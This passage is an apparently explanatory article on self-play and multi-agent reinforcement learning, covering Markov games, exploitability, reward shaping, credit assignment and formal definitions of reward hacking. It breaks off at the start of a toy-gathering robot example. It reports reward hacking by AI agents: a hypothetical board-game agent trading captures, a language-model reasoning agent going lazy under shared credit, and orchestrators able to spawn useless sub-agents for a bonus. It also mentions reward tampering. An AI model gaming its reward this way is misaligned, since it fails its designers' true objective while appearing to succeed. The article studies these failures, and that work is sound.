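# Self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning: reward definition, reward hacking and distribution shift

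## How agents learn by playing each other

In self-play, an artificial agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself, or with other roles of the same model, as its opponents, partners or problem-setters. Self-play is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the branch of machine learning in which two or more agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It produced the strongest backgammon and Go programs of their day, and researchers now use it to train language models on exercises that the models write themselves. An agent that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength and needs no human games to copy, but it only encounters the kinds of play that its own training produces.

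### Policies, rewards and Markov games

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, often with some randomness. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a point scored ten steps from now is worth about a third of a point scored now. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that $\gamma$ can also stand for the probability that the game continues after the current move. Reinforcement learning changes the policy only to raise the expected return, so anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the reward has no influence on what the agent learns.

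When a single agent learns in an environment with fixed rules, at least one policy is best in every state. This is no longer guaranteed when a second agent is also learning. Littman's 1994 paper brought the Markov game, a model from game theory that handles this case, to machine learning. A Markov game has a set of states, along with a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At each step, every agent picks an action and receives its own reward, and the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version in which each agent sees only its own observations, as a poker player sees her own cards but not her opponents'.

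The other agents in an agent's environment, whether opponents or partners, are called co-players. Littman points out that in many Markov games no policy is best against everyone, because how well a policy does depends on its co-players. Most of the difficulties with self-play come from this dependence.

Chess is a zero-sum game, since one player's win is the other's loss. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are in a common-payoff game because they share one result. Two drivers merging into one lane are in a general-sum game, in which interests partly overlap, since each wants to go first but neither wants a crash. Zhang and colleagues use "general-sum" more broadly, for any game that is not zero-sum. The reward each agent receives determines the type of game. If a programmer changes how a chess program scores its games, the program may no longer be playing a zero-sum game, even though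 the pieces move as before.

### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Suppose that the co-players' policies stay fixed. A best response is the policy that earns the most against them. In symbols, if $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, $\pi_i$ its policy and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone else,

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i}u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own. Every finite game has at least one, though it may require randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player picks among the three moves at random with equal probability.

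An equilibrium is not always a good outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who both lie serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven. If only one confesses, he serves one year and the other serves eight. Each prisoner saves a year by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess and serve seven years.

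Two-player zero-sum games are kinder. They have a single number $v^*$, the value of the game, which is what player 1 earns when both sides play perfectly. This makes it possible to measure how far a policy falls short. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of player 1's policy as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1)=v^*-\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The second term is $\pi_1$'s expected score against the opponent that lowers that score most. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The best response is to throw paper every time, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the first player loses 0.25 points a round on average. The value of the game is 0, so the first player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always throws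 rock has an exploitability of 1.

Papers scale this number differently, so published figures may not be directly comparable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) average the two players' shortfalls. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds them, which doubles the score for the same pair of policies.

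A policy with zero exploitability comes with a guarantee. If $\pi_1^*$ belongs to an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, then

$$u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)\ \ge\ v^*\quad\text{for every opponent policy }\pi_2$$

At the equilibrium, the opponent already plays its best response, and player 1's expected reward is $v^*$. If player 1 keeps its equilibrium policy and the opponent switches to any other, player 1's expected reward is at least as high. So, averaged over many games, the agent does no worse than the value of the game, even against an unfamiliar opponent.

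The result holds only if the policy is an exact equilibrium, which no training run reaches in a big game. It also applies only on average and under one fixed set of rules. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will beat a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays each move one-third of the time only breaks even on average against a player who always throws rock.

The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Cloud and colleagues point to one reason. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another still form an equilibrium, but in other games they may not. For example, "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria for drivers, but a driver following one will collide head-on with a driver following the other.

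Exploitability can also fail to separate strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play. Its exploitability is the same as that of a program that resigns every game, because a worst-case opponent beats both every time. Nobody can compute exact exploitability in large games such as two-player no-limit poker, which has roughly $10^{160}$ decision points, so researchers estimate it by training an opponent to exploit the agent.

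Littman's paper already contains a small experiment of this kind, in which two players contest a ball on a four-by-five grid. He trained one agent against another of the same design using Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action and takes the highest-valued one. This agent won 99.5% of its games against random play and 76.3% against a hand-written program. Littman then froze it and trained a challenger to beat it. The frozen agent won none of about 1,200 games against the challenger. A second agent, whose learning rule assumed the opponent would make the move most damaging to it, won only 53.7% of its games against the hand-written program but still won 37.5% against its own challenger.

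So the agent that looked better against ordinary opponents was far worse in the worst case. The game is a toy example, and the Q-learner was at a particular disadvantage because it could not randomise, and every predictable attack on such a small pitch can be blocked perfectly. Still, the weakness was not visible in its high win rates.

### Four ways to choose the opponent

In the simplest scheme, the current policy plays both sides in a batch of games. The learning algorithm then makes the moves that led to higher returns more likely, and the updated policy plays both sides in the next batch.

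TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated the chances of each result from a given position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. The network started with random weights. After every turn, an update pulled the earlier estimate towards the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the program reached a strong intermediate level from a bare description of the board, and came very close to the best humans when hand-crafted features were added. The 1993 version had played 1.5 million games against itself.

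AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, did the same for Go on a much larger scale and searched through possible continuations at each move. It started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A comparison version that learned from human games improved faster at first but ended up weaker.

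Conditions favoured both programs, since each played a two-player, zero-sum game with rules that settle who has won. Zhang and colleagues describe this scheme as effective where skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Where skill isn't transitive, the agent can cycle through strategies without improving overall, because it can learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones.

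The usual remedy is to save a frozen copy of the agent at intervals and use these copies as opponents in some of the games. Schemes differ in how they choose among the copies. Fictitious self-play samples all past versions with equal probability. Another variant samples only from the more recent versions. Prioritised fictitious self-play weights each past version, for example by $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against it and $p$ is a positive number. With $p=1$, a past version that the learner beats 40% of the time is chosen six times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time.

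OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-on-five video game Dota 2, mixed the two schemes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it played 80% of its games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. Every ten iterations, a copy of the current agent joined the pool of past versions.

In population training, the trainer chooses more deliberately what the next agent should learn to beat. The best-known form is Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). In each round, every policy in the population plays every other, which gives a table of results. The trainer treats the choice of which policy to play as a game, with the table as its payoffs, and solves it for an equilibrium, which is a mixture of the existing policies. A new policy then learns an approximate best response to that mixture and joins the population.

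Zhang and colleagues work through rock-paper-scissors with exact best responses. The population starts with "always rock" and adds the best response to it, "always paper". The equilibrium between those two is to play paper every time, so the next best response is "always scissors". With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy beats that mixture on average. An agent that played only its latest self would have gone from scissors back to rock and kept cycling. Each new member of the population requires a full training run and enlarges the payoff table. In a large game, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response, so a weakness can persist because no member of the population has learned to exploit it.

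The fourth scheme, the proposer-solver loop, has no match and no opponent in the usual sense. One role, the proposer, sets problems and another, the solver, answers them. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace it to work from 2017 and 2018 on navigation and control tasks; its use with language models is more recent. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have a single model play both roles on programming puzzles. For one type of puzzle, a round runs like this:

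1. The proposer sees a few of its own earlier puzzles and writes a new program with an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. If it fails, the puzzle goes in the bin; if it works, its output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output. It makes several attempts, which give an average success rate $\bar r$.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns $1-\bar r$, except that it earns nothing when the solver always succeeds or always fails.
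5. The training algorithm updates the one model on both sets of rewards, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses.

The proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver gets one attempt in eight right, and 0.125 if it gets seven right. This formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver manages at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The game is general-sum, since the proposer gains when the solver struggles but gets nothing when it fails outright. The proposer's reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, which is problems worth learning from. Bailey and colleagues, who call the proposer a Conjecturer, add a third role that grades the problems, because in long runs the Conjecturer learned to get its reward by posing needlessly convoluted ones.

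### One agent, three failures

A hypothetical board game helps distinguish the failures. The first player to move a piece to the far row wins, and a captured piece returns to its owner's home row. A designer wants an agent that wins.

Wins are rare early in training, so the designer gives the agent one point per capture so that it has something to learn from. Captured pieces return to play, so captures never run out. After a million games of self-play, the two copies spend the whole game letting each other capture pieces. Each collects 150 points before the move limit, and neither crosses the board. The true objective is winning, but the proxy reward (the measurable signal the agent trains on) is captures. Raising the proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective is called reward hacking. The capture points also turn a zero-sum game into one where both sides gain by not finishing.

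She switches to one point for a win and minus one for a loss, and retrains. The agent now beats all its earlier versions. Then a student wins nine games out of ten against it by running a single piece straight up the edge of the board, a plan that the copies had dropped early on. The reward and the rules are right, but the agent's exploitability was high all along, and games against its own copies never revealed it.

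After more training, the agent can stop the edge run. The tournament organisers then change a rule so that captured pieces leave the board for good. The agent's next opponent is a cautious hand-written program that it met throughout training and always beat. The agent keeps giving pieces away, because in training they came back, and it soon has none left. Even an exact equilibrium policy would have no protection, because its guarantee applied only to the old rules. TD-Gammon had a milder version of this problem. It trained without the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, and in 1998 it lost a 100-game exhibition match largely because of a single doubling blunder.

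The student and the rule change are both cases of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. The student was a new co-player, and the organisers' new rule changed the regime, meaning the conditions of play other than who the co-players are. The designer can tell the two cases apart by undoing one change at a time. If the familiar opponent replaces the student, the agent wins again. If the organisers restore the old rule, it stops running out of pieces. Neither fix would have helped the agent that traded captures, because it went wrong against its usual opponent and under its usual rules.

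## Choosing the reward when several agents learn

The designer of the hypothetical board game changed the game itself when she began rewarding wins instead of captures. A designer with several learning agents must decide what counts as success and whether to add smaller rewards for steps toward it. If the agents work as a team, she must also decide how much of the team's reward each one receives.

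### Wins or points

In Go, the player with the higher score wins, whatever the margin. AlphaGo Zero and the programs modelled on it learn only from who won, so a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty. When these programs are ahead near the end of a game, they tend to play slack moves that needlessly give away points.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, account for this by modelling the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the expected lead $d$:

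$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

The more certain the estimate of the lead, the larger $\beta$ is. With $\beta=1$, a move that turns a one-point lead into a two-point deficit cuts the chance of winning from 73% to 12%. When a player is 10 points ahead, wasting the same three points cuts it only from 99.995% to 99.91%. A program with even a small error in its estimates cannot tell the good move from the wasteful one, and would gain almost no extra reward if it could. The curve is just as flat for a player who is far behind, which makes these programs poor at handicap games.

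Slack moves are a fault for someone who wants to learn good endgame play from the program, but not for a designer who only wants wins, because they rarely turn a win into a loss.

The obvious alternative is to reward the margin. A player who could calculate every line to the end would still win every winnable game while maximising its margin, because any win is a better margin than any loss. Real programs cannot calculate that far, so they average over uncertain outcomes. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that a small chance of a huge win can then outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, while another wins by 40 points three times in ten and otherwise loses by 10. The expected margin is 0.5 points for the safe move and 5 for the gamble, so a program that maximises the expected margin chooses the gamble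 and loses 70% of the time.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, to play Go on a 9-by-9 board, using the final score difference as the training target instead of win or loss. After 1.4 million self-play games, the program played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper. It lost 14, though it had held a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly gave up a narrow win to attack for a larger one, and lost. It won 48% of its games against a version of the SAI program rated about 3000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3500.

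The result comes from one training run and one human opponent. The set-up was also a hybrid, because a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. The program overreached even though this selection rule still favoured winning.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, rewards both. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the utility of a final margin $x$ as

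$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $c$ sets how much the score matters; Wu started with 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The arctangent flattens for large margins, so on a full 19-by-19 board with $c=0.5$ and $x_0=0$, a 10-point win adds 0.15 to the utility and a 40-point win only 0.36. The safe move from the example above is now worth 1.01 and the gamble −0.40, so KataGo chooses the safe move.

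At the start of each search, KataGo sets the centre of the curve, $x_0$, to the margin that its network currently predicts. A program that is 30 points ahead is therefore on the steep part of the curve, where two or three points still make a difference. Wu's stated aims were better analysis of human games and better handicap play, but play becomes slightly less safe. With the settings above, the formula ranks a 90% chance of winning by 40 points, with a 10% chance of losing by half a point, above a guaranteed half-point win.

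SAI gets a similar result without rewarding points. It trains on wins and losses in games with many different point handicaps. When it is well ahead, it can choose moves as though it had lost part of its lead, so that each point again makes a noticeable difference to its estimated chance of winning.

### Rewards on the way to the goal

A win or a loss gives a Go program little information, since it receives only one result for a whole game's worth of moves. Wu added information without changing the reward by training KataGo's network to also predict who will own each point of the board at the end. After a defeat, the network gets direct feedback on the region it misjudged. More often, designers add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. The capture points that ruined the board game were an example of shaping.

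One form of shaping avoids that outcome. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When play moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives, on top of its normal reward,

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

In the board game, the potential could be the number of rows that the leading piece has advanced. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent receives $0.9\times3-2=0.7$ when the piece moves from row 2 to row 3. If the piece steps back on the next turn, the agent receives $0.9\times2-3=-1.2$, which is −1.08 after discounting, for a total of −0.38. If the piece instead stays on row 2 for both turns, the agent receives −0.2 and then −0.18 after discounting. The total is again −0.38, so the agent gains nothing by moving the piece back and forth.

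This holds for any path, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and the two cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

In a game that ends, the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. The only potential left in each agent's return is then that of the starting state, which no agent's policy can affect. Each agent's return therefore shifts by a constant that doesn't depend on any agent's policy, so the best responses and Nash equilibria don't change.

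Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced this form of shaping in 1999 and proved that it leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that it also preserves the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game, even if the potential changes during training. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse for general-sum Markov games, which is that any bonus that depends on state transitions but isn't potential-based may change the equilibria of some game. Such a bonus may still be harmless in the designer's own game, but the designer has no guarantee of that.

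The guarantee covers only which equilibria exist, and a game can have good and bad ones. Potential-based shaping cannot remove "everyone keeps left" or "everyone keeps right" from the drivers' game, but it can influence which of them the learners settle on. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed potential may lead learners to a worse equilibrium, and according to *SAT-MARL* (2020), shaping can raise or lower performance depending on the scenario and the potential. The proof also requires the same $\gamma$ in the shaping term and in the learning algorithm. *SAT-MARL* used 1.0 for the shaping and 0.95 for most of its learners. It reports that this mismatch had a negligible effect in practice, and adds that learners built on deep neural networks have no proof of optimality in any case.

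By contrast, a bonus that depends on how the other agents fare can change the game's equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. With the prison terms used earlier, two prisoners who both lie serve four years between them. If only one confesses, the total is nine, and if both do, it is fourteen. A prisoner who wants to minimise the total does better by lying, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium moves from "both confess" to "both lie". The designer may want this change, but the agents are no longer solving the original game.

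The capture points accidentally changed the board game in the same way. One fix is to subtract the opponent's capture bonus from the agent's own. This makes the game zero-sum again, so two copies that each make 150 captures get no net bonus.

Large projects have shaped rewards without the guarantee. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the shaped reward of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system of 2019, as loosely modelled on potentials, but says the guarantees do not apply. The designers also had to weight rewards by game time, because players grow far more powerful over the course of a match and the available rewards grow with them. Without this weighting, learning would have concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening.

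### One reward for the whole team

When agents work together, the simplest choice is to give each one the team's result as its reward. No agent can then gain by harming a teammate. But a shared reward contains little information about which agents earned it. If five agents act at once and the team scores, each learns that what it just did was good, even if it did nothing. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit-assignment problem.

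The problem can produce agents that never start working. Suppose one agent becomes competent first. A second agent's clumsy early attempts get in its way and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to keep still. It would do better to learn to help, but it may never get the practice it needs.

The difference reward addresses this by comparing the team's result $G$ with the result the team would have had without agent $i$:

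$$D_i=G(\text{all})-G(\text{all without }i)$$

Suppose three drones photograph fields, and the team result is the number of different fields they cover. Drone A covers fields 1, 2 and 3, drone B covers 3, 4 and 5, and drone C stays on the ground. The team result is 5, so each drone receives 5 under a shared reward. Without A the team would have covered three fields, so A's difference reward is $D_A=5-3=2$. Similarly, $D_B=2$ and $D_C=0$. If C then takes off and photographs field 3 again while B adds field 6, C's shared reward rises from 5 to 6 although C added no new field, and its difference reward stays at 0.

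The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so if the agent changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs, $D_i$ rises or falls by exactly as much as $G$. An agent that improves its own difference reward therefore improves the team's result, and the equilibria are the same as under the shared reward. The difference reward also removes most of the noise from the teammates' successes and failures.

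Difference rewards do not add up to the team's result. In the example, field 3 counts for neither A nor B, because each would have covered it without the other. If two drones both cover the only field, each receives 0. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's marginal contribution over every possible group of teammates, which gives the two drones half a point each. The number of groups doubles with every agent added, so exact values soon take too much computation. Even the plain difference reward requires a simulator that can run the case without the agent, or a model that can estimate the result.

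*MARS-RA* (2026) combines credit assignment with potentials for robots and other embodied agents that cooperate. It uses comparisons to score the agents' contributions, then uses the score as a potential. Because the scores change during training, the method relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials. A wrong score can then slow or misdirect learning, but in theory it cannot create a new equilibrium in which agents pursue the score.

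OpenAI Five used something cruder. Let $\rho_i$ be the reward that hero $i$ earns for its own actions and $\bar\rho$ the average over the five heroes on its team. Hero $i$ then receives

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

The designers called $\tau$ "team spirit". If one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, then at $\tau=0$ the hero keeps all 5, and at $\tau=1$ each hero gets 1. At $\tau=0.4$ the earner gets 3.4 and each of the others gets 0.4. The designers ultimately cared about $\tau=1$, since the whole team wins or loses the match. They used lower values early in training because a hero that is still learning to fight needs a reward that shows whether its own actions worked. They knew this early reward was wrong, but it was easier to learn from. This approach is sound only if the heroes can later unlearn any selfish behavior they picked up while $\tau$ was low.

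### Individual rewards and the common pot

Sometimes each agent's reward is its own earnings, even though the designer cares about the total. In a public-goods game, for example, four players each hold 10 points and may put them into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes all 10 points, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player gets back 16, a net gain of 6.

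But of the 16 points that a contribution of 10 produces, only 4 return to the player who made it. Contributing costs that player 6, whatever the others do:

| Other players who contribute | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from keeping the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +6 | +12 |
| 2 | +2 | +8 |
| 1 | −2 | +4 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 |

Each agent does better in the right-hand column, so learners that maximise their own return stop contributing, and all four end with 0 instead of 6. Nobody contributing is the only Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that learners improving independently converge to a Nash equilibrium when each agent's reward is the sum of a part common to all agents and a part that depends only on its own action. The public-goods game has this form because everyone gets the same share of the pot and each player pays for its own contribution. The result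 therefore implies that the learners will reliably converge to nobody contributing, and that more training would not help.

The designer wanted a large group total but wrote a reward for individual totals. The agents follow that reward as written, so their behavior is neither reward hacking nor a failure to learn.

If she wants to maximise the group total, she can reward it directly. Each contribution raises the total by 6, because its owner loses 6 and the other three gain 4 each. She could also use the difference reward. The total gain is 24 when everyone contributes and 18 when one player holds back, so $D_i=6$ for contributing and 0 for holding back. Under either reward, contributing becomes the best response. An agent trained this way will also keep contributing when the other three players never do, which loses its owner 6 points a round. That is fine if one organisation runs all four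 agents, but less so if they belong to competitors.

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that Sony AI presented in 2022, had a reward designed to discourage unsporting driving. Drivers in the video game Gran Turismo can get ahead by shoving a rival off the track. Human racing has rules against this, but stewards apply them by judgement, and training requires a numerical reward. Sophy's designers rewarded progress along the track and overtaking, and subtracted points for collisions, including running into the car in front. These penalties were meant to change the equilibrium, so potential-based shaping, which preserves equilibria, would have been useless. The designers set the size of the penalties by trial and judgement. If the penalties are too small, the agent barges into other cars, and if they are too large, a driver can take any corner from it by steering towards it.

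### Teams of language models

Developers now train several language-model agents to work on one task, and the old problems have returned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which one language model plays two roles to solve mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and gives instructions, and a "reasoning" agent carries out the calculations. The agents take turns, and every turn receives the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right.

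The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one turn at a time and recording how much the probabilities for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, as it left turns blank or copied and summarised what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so training had essentially no effect on accuracy there. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 52.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the same model trained as a single agent averaged 55.1%.

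Besides the shared credit, the paper attributes the laziness to a detail of the training formula, which divides the update from each attempt by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the shorter one counts three times as much. Dialogues with blank or copied turns tended to be short, so training reinforced them. The paper's own mathematics implies that the formula also penalizes each turn of a short failure more heavily, because the divisor is smaller, although the paper claims the reverse. The bias can therefore explain why laziness spreads through successful attempts, but not through failed ones.

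The remedy removes the division, adds a bonus for turns that influence what follows, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A single attempt measures influence unreliably, so the method averages over similar turns from many attempts, an idea borrowed from the Shapley value. The average score rose to 58.4% with the smaller model and to 62.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 58.1% for the larger model trained alone. Putting the division back lowered the smaller model's score on every benchmark in that comparison, but some of the benchmarks are tiny. On the AIME 2024 competition, the drop from 20% to 13.3% is a difference of two problems out of thirty. The influence bonus is itself a proxy, since a turn can influence the other agent by misleading it.

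Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, avoided having to divide credit among agents by training only one of them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name, describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier stage of training. Moonshot's stated reason for freezing them is that the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. Freezing them makes their output part of the environment, so training the orchestrator is close to a single-agent problem, but the sub-agents never learn to work better with it.

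The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the task. On its own it led to what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns what delegation could achieve. So $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents. An orchestrator can hack this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work usefully. The remaining part, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards sub-agents for completing their assignments. An orchestrator could presumably still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial tasks. Over the course of training, the designers reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that only the task result counted at the end. Kimi's announcement of the model calls this staged reward shaping. Team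 spirit in OpenAI Five followed the same logic, with an early reward that helped learning start and later gave way to the one the designers cared about.

A second safeguard is to measure time in critical steps. The system adds the orchestrator's own steps in each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent, then sums over all stages. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step launching three sub-agents, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps. That makes 61 steps of work but 41 critical steps. Launching five more sub-agents on unnecessary tasks leaves the figure at 41, while splitting the 40-step job into two jobs of 20 reduces it to 21. Under a limit on critical steps, the orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work well, but not from simply launching more sub-agents.

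*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for speed-up over working serially, but Moonshot's own report calls it an instantiation reward, earned by creating sub-agents. If the reward were for speed-up, an orchestrator could not earn it by creating useless sub-agents, and there would be less need for the finishing bonus.

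In Moonshot's own tests, K2.5 scored 78.4% with sub-agents and 60.6% without on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts, it scored 79.0% with sub-agents and 72.7% without. Moonshot has since used the same training method for Kimi K2.6, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives a maximum of 300 sub-agents, up from 100. The K2.5 scores compare a team with a lone agent rather than different rewards, so the gain could come largely from having many helpers with fresh working memory. Measuring the reward's effect would require a training run without the bonuses, and *Orchestration Traces* notes that the public material lacks the detail needed to reproduce the training.

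## Reward hacking with more than one agent

An orchestrator that launches useless sub-agents for a bonus is hacking its reward, just as the two board-game copies did when they traded captures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define exactly when this can happen. They compare two scores for each policy $\pi$: its expected return under the proxy reward, $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$, and its expected return under the true objective, $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

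$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. One such pair of policies is enough to meet the definition, even if training never moves from the first to the second. The definition is this strict because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through.

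Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the owner values each room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because the robot can gain a point only by cleaning one more rewarded room, and the most it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen, so the owner never ends up worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more.

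The first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has a return of 0.6 on both. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score.

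Nearly every proxy in use is hackable by this standard, so calling a proxy hackable is a weak warning and does not show how often the harm occurs. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which researchers wrote proxies by hand for nine settings, and training produced reward hacking in five.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a different definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true objective under a reference policy, such as the one the designer would otherwise use. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that earns the most proxy reward does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. A proxy that ranks some mediocre policy too high is not hackable for that reason alone.

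Both definitions deal with one agent in a fixed environment. When there are several agents, a proxy reward can be hackable with some co-players but not others.

### What does not count as hacking

The student who beat the board-game agent by running a piece up the edge exploited a weakness in its play. This was not reward hacking, because she wanted to win and did, and the agent's reward fell along with its results.

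Whether an agent that exploits a simulator bug is reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. Suppose a walking robot learns a gait that works only because the simulator miscalculates friction. If the designer wants a robot that can walk across a real floor, the gait is reward hacking, because it raises the proxy reward but fails the objective. If she wants the fastest time in that simulator, the gait is a good solution.

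The case that is hardest to separate from reward hacking is a badly chosen reward that the agents followed, as in the public-goods game. Under the formal definition, a player's own earnings are hackable when measured against the group total, since keeping its 10 points raises its earnings and lowers the total. But the earnings were real, and the reward measured them correctly. A practical test is to imagine that the reward perfectly measured whatever it was supposed to track. The copies that traded captures would stop trading them, because their points were supposed to track progress towards winning, but the players in the public-goods game would behave as before, because the designer had chosen the wrong quantity to track.

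Skalse and colleagues count reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, one in which an agent interferes with the sensor or memory that produces its reward. They add that the line between tampering and other hacking is imprecise, and it is especially hard to draw when a language model judges its own answers.

### Two robots and a patch

A hypothetical example shows how a second agent can make a fix for reward hacking fail. Twenty toys are scattered around a playroom, and a robot has an hour to gather them into its basket. The designer wants as many toys as possible off the floor at the end of the hour, but the robot earns one point each time it picks up a toy. Finding and picking up a scattered toy takes three minutes, while dropping a toy from the basket and picking it up again takes one minute.

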